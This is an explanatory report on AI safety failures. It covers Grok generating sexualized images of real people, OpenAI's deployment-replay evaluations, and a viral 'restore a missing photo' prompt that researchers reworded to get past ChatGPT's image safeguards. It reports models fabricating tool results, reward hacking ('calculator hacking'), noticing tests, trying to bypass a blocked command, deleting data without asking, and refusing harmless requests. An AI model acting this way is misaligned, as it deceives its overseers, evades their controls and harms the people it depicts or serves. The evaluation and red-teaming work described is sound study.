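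An AI model read each conversation, compared the images before and after editing, and flagged 2,643 cases in which a user explicitly requested intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. One of the researchers then checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the photo. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%. The researchers acknowledge that a user's wording is weak evidence of consent, but the January estimates had even less evidence.

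The check removed 42% of the flags as false alarms. The model had wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the conversations that the researchers did not count as abuse, but there were so many of these conversations that the errors made up a large share of the flags.

The drop from 65% in January to 3% in the spring does not show how well X's restrictions worked, because CCDH counted revealing pictures of any origin, while the Delft group counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The Delft data also begin at least five weeks after the January 14 restriction, so there is no earlier period for comparison. They do show that the abuse continued after X announced a technical block against it. It recurred throughout the five weeks studied, and on one day the share passed 6%.

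The researchers had a language model sort summaries of the 1,526 conversations into 11 overlapping categories of request. The most common was making clothes more revealing (60.4%), followed by changing the person's outfit into a sexualized one (54.1%) and removing clothes or increasing nudity (42.2%). Others involved the person's pose, body or face, or things added to the scene. Replacing clothes with swimwear, the kind of edit that had made the trend famous, appeared in only 5.2%. X had specifically mentioned bikinis in its January announcement, so users may have switched to requests it had not named, but nobody can confirm this without earlier data.

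Three quarters of the conversations fell into two or more categories. Many of the edits would look innocuous on their own, and the harm came from their combined effect on a picture of a real person. Suppose a filter rates each edit from 0 to 10 for how much it sexualizes a picture, and blocks anything rated 5 or more. Three edits rated 2 would all pass, but together they might produce a picture the filter would have blocked if someone had asked for it in one step. The small changes in the photo-copying trend of 2025 added up in much the same way, though nobody had intended them to. In some of the Grok cases, the instruction was harmless on its own and the sexual content came from a second picture the user had attached. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a filter has to check the whole conversation, including the original photo, any reference pictures and the finished image, before Grok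 posts anything.

By spring, a small group of users was making many of the requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the data who had asked for an image, and nine of those users accounted for a fifth of the cases. A model labeled about 81% of the people targeted as feminine-looking. It labeled 23% as private individuals, but that figure is a rough guide at best, because the model's labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time in a check.

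### A common failure

A small test would have found this failure. If Grok had complied with only one in five such requests, 20 test requests would have exposed the problem about 99 times in 100. Even CCDH's lowest figure, the 0.5% of images that sexualized children, is large by the standards of safety testing. A random sample of 600 images from those days would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

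Testers also had good reason to try such requests, because apps and websites for undressing people in photos were already notorious. Google's testers in 2024, by contrast, could hardly have expected anyone to ask how many rocks to eat. xAI could not have measured demand in a small test, so it may have known what Grok would do and still not have expected 4.4 million images in nine days. The trend therefore exposed a choice about what to permit and multiplied the consequences of that choice.

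Much of the evidence about xAI's choice of safeguards comes from its opponents. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, sued in November 2026 and argues that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Jones as writing that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". According to the complaint, Grok's published standing instructions included the direction to "assume good intent" and placed minimal restrictions on sexual content, and xAI marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. No court has ruled on these claims.

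Others point to neglect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed under European law assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The public evidence does not settle whether xAI never checked for the risks or checked and released the feature anyway. But X announced its technical block 16 days after launching the feature, which suggests that a similar block would have been feasible before launch.

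### The companies' position

Musk's companies hold that the people who make illegal images are responsible for them. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes X's safety team as saying in early January that anyone prompting Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) reports that this was the company's first suit against a user.

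xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. In its reply to the state lawsuits, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither this nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place on X or in Grok. It said that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

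Users did choose the photos and write the requests, and some of them committed serious crimes. The company can also allow sexual images of invented adults without allowing abuse, and CCDH's total includes an unknown number of such images. The Delft data suggest that acting against individual accounts could help a good deal, since nine people were behind a fifth of the cases. But the explanation that bad actors found ways around the rules fits January less well. By the lower of the two estimates, two in five of the images Grok posted were sexualized pictures of women, and simple requests were enough to get them.

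### Regulators and courts

Nearly a year later, the main official investigations are still open. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one into X on January 12. It said in February that the law did not let it include xAI or the creation of illegal images by standalone chatbots, as MLex reported in *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026). This excluded Grok's standalone app and website, which X's own restriction had also left out. Ofcom also announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert.

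In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), records that X had meanwhile fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

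The European Commission began its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said it would examine whether X had assessed and reduced these risks before adding Grok's functions to the network in the EU. The case was still undecided on December 3, when Vergnolle argued that X should have covered Grok in its risk reports. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

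In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14. xAI failed to block a Minnesota law that, starting on August 1, bans apps and websites that let users generate sexualized images of people without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. Women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual situations are suing xAI in a proposed class action. In September, a federal judge in California refused to pause that case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A second proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI used abusive images made by Grok to train it further. If that is true, the trend could have made later versions more likely to fail.

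Virginia and Oregon filed their lawsuits on November 23 under consumer protection law. Both states allege that the companies misled the public about their safeguards. Virginia's examples include X's January statements about the new restrictions, because people could still make the same kinds of images in the app and on the website. It also argues that limiting the feature to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. Oregon makes a further claim, that the companies broke its law on trade practices simply by putting out a chatbot without enough protection against misuse (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation, with the number of violations to be settled at trial.

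## December 2025 to June 2026: replaying real conversations before release

A tester could have exposed Grok's failure with twenty requests, but only by thinking of the right kind of request. In December 2025, the month the Grok trend began, OpenAI described a testing method that relies less on such guesses. Testers take real conversations with a released model, remove its last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. The new replies show roughly how the unreleased model will behave if people keep asking for the same things.

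Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll introduced the idea on OpenAI's alignment blog, in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. OpenAI tried it before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) published a full account in June, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. By then the method was called Deployment Simulation, and they had compared its forecasts with what happened after real releases.

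### From old conversations to a forecast

OpenAI randomly samples user messages from recent production traffic. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to that point (the prefix) and deletes everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on OpenAI's list. For each kind on the updated list, OpenAI sets fixed instructions for the model that grades the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast rate. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the flagged share with the forecast.

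The forecast is that a model will fail about as often after release as it does on prefixes from conversations with another model. GPT-5.4 gave harassing replies at a rate of 36.5 per 100,000 on prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations and 63.4 per 100,000 after release, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7.

Freezing the graders keeps the comparison fair, because nobody can improve a forecast afterwards by redefining the failure. But the graders can still be inaccurate. If a grader misses about half of all failures both in the replay and after the release, the forecast can match the observed rate even though both are about half the true rate.

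The method also replays only one reply per conversation, so it doesn't capture how a user might have responded differently to the new model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

### Whose conversations OpenAI replayed

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All of them used the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer. Software removed account identifiers and personal details before the analysis.

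GPT-5 graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven cover replies that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly cover misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer and the user want, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and the coding agent Codex. Because of technical limits, it also excludes every conversation with a file attachment, and therefore any prompt trend that asks people to upload a photo. People may well prefer temporary chats for requests they don't want on record, so the measured rates could be too low for some kinds of failure. Williams and colleagues say only that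 their rates best represent the traffic that remained.

### Predicting which failures will increase

The simplest question about a known failure before a release is whether it will become more or less common. OpenAI's older way of predicting this uses Challenging Prompts, a test set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the forbidden-content categories, so there are 27 rises or falls to predict across three releases after GPT-5.

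In 13 of the 27 cases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in seven. Replay's one miss was sexual content from GPT-5.2, which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 although replay had predicted a fall. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content. That test had recorded no such failures for any of the four models, so it could not predict a change in either direction.

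In the other 14 cases, where rates moved less, replay was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, about as often as a coin toss. This is not a serious weakness, because small changes are hard to predict and matter less. But replay's 92% success rate applies only to large changes, a condition missing from the key points at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For large changes across all 20 categories, replay was right 84% of the time.

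### Predicting the rates

Replay also forecasts the failure rate, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts cannot do directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

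| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were impressive. Replies that misstated or invented a tool's results became three times as common, and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. Other forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change. For example, the rate at which GPT-5.4 fabricated facts was much closer to GPT-5.2's rate than to the forecast.

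Williams and colleagues made that simple assumption their main point of comparison, and overall replay did not beat it. They scored both methods by negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed results are under a forecast. If p is the forecast rate and k the observed one, the score per reply is

−[k log p + (1 − k) log(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Replay scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to replay about two thirds of the time.

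This result depended on a few categories, because the score gives more weight to common failures. Replay did worse on fabricated facts by about as much as it did better on lying about tools, and it would have had the better average if fabricated facts were left out. The test therefore shows no advantage for replay, but it is only weak evidence that there is none.

OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Replay had the smaller error in eight of them, compared with three of the nine categories that changed less. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before the release which categories will have them. Selecting those categories afterwards also guarantees that the assumption of no change will perform badly, because it was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one.

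Replay did somewhat better against Challenging Prompts. To convert that test's scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and observed rates of the three earlier models. Replay's forecasts were better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047).

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in November 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that scores well in training without doing what the developers intended.

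A prompt trend is unlikely to expose a fault like calculator hacking, because a user who asks for a calculation and gets the right answer has little reason to complain, and nobody would copy the prompt for fun. The automated audit can find such a fault because it covers what the model did as well as what it told the user. When Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a replay with GPT-5.1, it detected calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about the problem before the release.

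The audit's detection of calculator hacking is the best evidence that replay can reveal failures nobody has listed, but it is a single case. OpenAI ran the audit after it knew about the fault, and calculator hacking was fairly common. The researchers knew of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, so they could not measure how often the audit misses one.

Even once the failure was on the list, the replay underestimated how common it would be. It forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but the observed rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

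### What the researchers corrected

The researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, publicly filing them and the rules for judging them before looking at the results. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, and say this was before the model's release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated March 5. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the conversations used to check the forecasts date from March 12 to 26.

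More importantly, the researchers made the replay more realistic after the release and filed new forecasts on April 20. The table above shows these later forecasts. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the results until April 21, so the researchers could not have fitted the forecasts to them. However, the new forecasts came too late to inform the release.

After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes. They had miscalculated the rates from Challenging Prompts, and correcting them made that test stronger. They had also entered the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.2 as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The table shows how the comparisons changed. Each cell gives the number of categories in which replay scored better, followed by the p-value for the average score.

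| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | 11 of 20 (0.64) | 7 of 9 (0.13) |
| April 20 forecasts | 12 of 20 (0.20) | 8 of 9 (0.006) |
| After both corrections | 11 of 20 (0.66) | 6 of 9 (0.047) |

Both corrections weakened the results for the researchers' own method, and they published every version. They state that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts does not count as a confirmed prediction, despite its p-value, because they changed the calculation after seeing the results. In the first row, which is the fairest guide to what OpenAI could have known in early March, replay had no statistically clear advantage over either alternative.

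### The environment mattered more than the prompts

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different requests, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

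In the first ratio on the right, the model and the source of the prompts are the same, so any difference comes from the environment. In the second, the model and the environment are the same and only the prompts differ.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment, although the researchers had expected prompts to matter more. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The full error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that it ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch it has since fixed. If so, the method should now be considerably more accurate than it was for GPT-5.4.

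The small effect of prompts offers limited reassurance because it was measured on one pair of models, using prefixes from December and January to represent conversations in March, and the mix of requests to ChatGPT apparently changed little in between. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that replay would still work after a sudden change in what people can do with a model. They also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but it still suggests that the newest conversations make the best prefixes.

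### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. In March 2026, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog reported that this behavior had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. A replayed conversation should contain fewer clues that it is a test, because a real person wrote the request for a real purpose.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was real or an evaluation. Graders also read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, for statements that it was being tested. Finally, they looked there for reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The comparison included six groups of traditional tests, from mathematics problems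 to scenarios designed to elicit deception.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Traditional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations the model mistook for tests came from people trying out ChatGPT or wanting help with schoolwork.

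The results strongly support the claim that replays look like normal use to GPT-5.2. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI's older methods, because the six groups did not include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. The near-perfect detection rates are for tests that people or programs wrote from scratch. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests draw on production traffic and do not have this problem.

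### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They showed a third model the real ending of a task next to a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. With all of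 these, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself produced rates of misaligned behavior close to those in the original tasks. Comparing these rates is a more direct check than the guessing game, since a simulation could look convincing and still change how often the model misbehaves.

### A public substitute for private conversations

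Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether these old chats could replace recent ones. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 randomly chosen chats.

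For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly accurate given that the chats are two to three years old. About two thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although the chats predate the calculator hacking problem.

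Individual forecasts could be much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but should be cautious about using it to rank two similar models.

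WildChat did much worse on six categories related to agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. These include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times they report across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Larger errors in these categories do make sense, because WildChat contains few agentic conversations.

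Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error of misalignment forecasts rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. A grader can more easily judge whether a model hid its doubts when the chain of thought shows that it had some.

### Agreement with Anthropic's Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies, sending 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. They asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies without giving it a list of categories. They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations designed to elicit serious misbehavior, such as deception or resistance to oversight.

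Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.973, the value you would get by moving one model two places in one of two identical lists. This agreement is surprising because one method uses everyday chats and the other uses scenarios designed to bring out dangerous behavior.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods, but do not know which is correct. Everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, inexpensive tests on ordinary prompts would provide some evidence about rare and serious failures. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as made-up facts or giving in to requests too easily. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure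 general quality.

The comparison has other weaknesses. An OpenAI model judged the replies and may have favored OpenAI's. Using o3 as the judge instead reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The Petri scores came from a published chart, and the researchers had to infer some of the models' names from release dates. Both methods also show models improving over time, so some of the agreement may reflect that newer models do better on most tests.

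### The floor at 1 in 200,000

OpenAI states that its experiments cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit follows from the sample size. In 200,000 replays, a failure with that rate would appear once on average and not at all about 37% of the time. A failure occurring once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing even in a million replays.

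The floor is high for a product as large as ChatGPT. If each of its 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent one message in a week, a failure at the floor would have occurred 2,500 times. The floor also applies to the average over all traffic, so a prompt that fails every time but makes up only one message in a million is well below it until people start copying the prompt.

A new kind of failure has to be even more common before the researchers can rule it out. After GPT-5.4's release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They calculated that this would exclude, with 95% confidence, any new kind that occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, or about 20 examples in the sample. But the calculation assumes that the audit catches every kind of failure with at least ten examples in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only direct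 evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

More replays would lower the floor, but the cost grows in proportion. Williams and colleagues instead suggest stratified sampling, which would skew the sample towards misbehavior and then correct for the bias, as importance sampling does. Neither approach can reveal a failure that depends on requests nobody has made yet, and OpenAI describes replay as an addition to red-teaming rather than a replacement.

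### From pilot to routine use

OpenAI now reports replays in its system cards, and the cards' tone has become more confident. The card for GPT-5.4 called the method a pilot and used it mainly to check for large increases in bad behavior. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described it as "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI suspected that the software that removes personal details was causing false alarms, which may explain an apparent increase in fabricated facts.

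By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) was presenting replay results as forecasts for the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared replays of the new model and GPT-5.5 on conversations from the same source. If the replay environment understates both models' failures by the same factor, the comparison still gives the right relative change. The card predicted that forbidden content would stay about the same on average, but that forbidden sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that this did not materially change the model's overall risk. Its standard for calling a change significant was loose enough that, with 20 categories, it would flag about two even if nothing had changed.

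The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. A few months earlier, this result would have been weak evidence, because the replay of GPT-5.4 had almost missed a fairly common failure. The environment has improved since then. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment, though several of the misalignment errors were too large to be due to chance.

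OpenAI did not complete the last step of its method for GPT-5.5, which was to compare its forecasts with the observed rates. It had changed the replay so much since April that the comparison would not have been fair, and it promised to make this possible in future. Without that check, readers of a system card have to trust the forecasts. The July card also excluded all conversations that used anything other than text.

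For coding agents, the July replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. Monitoring of its real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags at or above this severity and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73.

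Replay also lost some of its main advantage in that comparison. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the awareness the models expressed does not explain the gap.

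The graders also rely on the chain of thought, where, according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehavior that has become harder to see. But at least part of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests based on its actions. After a safety check blocked a command, for example, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

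## May to July 2026: the request to restore a missing photo

In the two months before OpenAI's text-only replay of July 2026, people followed a trend of asking ChatGPT to restore an attached photo without attaching one. ChatGPT should have told them the photo was missing, but it made up a strange and sometimes frightening picture. A security company then found that slightly different wording produced graphic violent and sexual images, which OpenAI's safeguards should have stopped.

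### How the prompt spread

It is not clear who first noticed the fault. On May 1, Ludditus' blog post *Gemini's Nano Banana can make up context when there isn't any* (2026) described Google's image model inventing pictures, and an update added many more examples from Reddit. Mindgard, a British security company, reports in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that a ChatGPT prompt that produced uncanny images was already viral in early May. The company later tested the prompt.

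The technology press began covering the trend about a month later. Digital Trends' *I asked ChatGPT to restore an image* (2026) appeared on June 7, with a headline about a naked man with a fish's head. On June 8, TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026) described the trend to readers in Taiwan, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* credited the discovery to a post on X by Kris Kashtanova, where other users were replying with their own results.

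According to TechNews, the viral prompt asked the model to restore a photo and told it not to ask for the file. Android Authority suspected that this restriction, combined with an instruction to create an image, caused the fault. That is plausible, because a model that obeys both instructions can hardly avoid inventing something. But ChatGPT could still have said that the photo was missing without asking for it.

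Users had no picture of their own to add, unlike in most photo trends, so people who copied the prompt exactly sent almost identical requests. OpenAI could have reproduced most of this trend by running the prompt a few thousand times and counting the disturbing results.

### ChatGPT and Gemini failed under opposite conditions

Android Authority's reporter tried the request on two chatbots, first with no attachment and then with a blank white image.

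| What the reporter attached | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Said that there was no image | Invented pictures |
| A blank white image | Invented pictures | Returned the blank image |

Each chatbot handled one version of the problem correctly and failed on the other. A tester who tried only one version would have missed one chatbot's fault. Tests for missing input therefore need to include several cases, such as an empty file or a damaged one.

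Other people had been getting invented pictures without attaching anything, but ChatGPT kept telling the reporter that the attachment was missing, even when the reporter insisted that there was one. The difference could be due to chance. If ChatGPT invented a picture in one run out of five, five tries in a row would produce no invented pictures about a third of the time. OpenAI may also have changed something by then, or the reporter's account may have used a different model.

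Most of Gemini's pictures were weird but fairly harmless. The third "seemed to border on the illegal", and Android Authority did not publish it. If one picture in a thousand were that bad, three tries would produce one about 0.3% of the time, so the true rate for this prompt was probably higher. But one bad picture in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%, and a reporter who had seen only harmless pictures would have had less reason to mention them.

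When the reporter complained, ChatGPT agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore. That answer is poor evidence of why it went wrong, since a chatbot can produce a reasonable apology for almost any mistake. But it does suggest that the model could work out the right response once asked about it directly. The car-wash question showed a similar gap between what models can recognize and what they do.

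### What Mindgard found

In early May, Jim Nightingale, a researcher at Mindgard, changed a word or two of the viral prompt, and ChatGPT began to produce images of extreme violence and sexual abuse. Mindgard sells red-teaming, so it benefits from publicity about faults like this one. The BBC saw some of the images and withheld the wording of the prompt. It identified the model as GPT-5.4 in its report, which MyJoyOnline republished on June 18. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor of computing at Lancaster University, told the BBC that the results were "very gruesome, sometimes sexualised, sometimes both together".

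The people in these pictures were adults the model had invented. In February, Mindgard had also described a way to put real people's faces on nude images, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new image it had made with a different method.

Like the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested on text models, Mindgard's small change to the prompt had a large effect. With enough users rewording the viral prompt, one of them would probably have made a similar change by accident. Mindgard was deliberately looking for problems, but Android Authority's reporter got an unpublishable picture from Gemini while trying out a joke.

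### OpenAI's response

Mindgard reported its findings to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, so someone there may have read the report. The researchers got around the block easily.

OpenAI said it investigated the trend and introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt" after the BBC contacted it in June. Mindgard's researchers made further small changes to the wording and still got disturbing images. The BBC understood that OpenAI was still adding measures to discourage the model from generating images in response to the prompt. According to Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT investigated after researchers claim simple prompt generated explicit AI images*, the company was also working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing photo.

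On July 14, Mindgard wrote that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix. In a follow-up audit, a slightly changed prompt had produced the same behavior. Mindgard concluded that OpenAI had probably added a simple classifier, a program that recognizes certain requests, without changing the model's underlying tendency.

That conclusion fits the evidence, but so do others. For example, OpenAI might have retrained the model on a few versions of the prompt, and the model might have learned to refuse little beyond those. Outsiders can see that a fix fails on new wordings, but they can't see how it works.

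Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on evaluating AI models who was not involved in the research, called the contest between safeguards and the people who get around them "a game of cat and mouse". The UK's AI Security Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested the year before. Nobody could reasonably expect OpenAI to block every possible wording, but Mindgard had given the company a working example weeks before the BBC called, and close variants still worked in July.

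### Two faults that need different fixes

The first fault is that the model gives no warning when its input is missing. This is mostly harmless when the result is a picture of a man with a fish's head, but someone who forgets to attach a contract and gets an invented summary of it would be much worse off.

The second fault is that the safeguards let forbidden pictures through. OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT prohibit extreme gore and depictions of non-consensual sexual acts, except in contexts such as news, history or art. According to Malwarebytes, neither OpenAI's check on requests nor its check on finished pictures stopped Mindgard's images.

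The request was hard to check because its text did not specify what the picture should show. That did not make the output harder to check, since a graphic picture looks the same whatever the prompt was. ChatGPT gave one of the images the title "Grim crime scene aftermath", so some part of the product had accurately described the content, and OpenAI could have used that description to block the picture.

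Meanwhile, ChatGPT was blocking harmless requests. Ludditus asked it to redraw a picture badly, in the style of a clumsy computer sketch, and ChatGPT refused. It said its filters had probably mistaken words such as "pathetic" for abuse of a person. A chatbot's account of its own filters may be wrong, but a filter that reacts to harsh words would make this mistake, and could also miss a harmful request that contains no harsh words.

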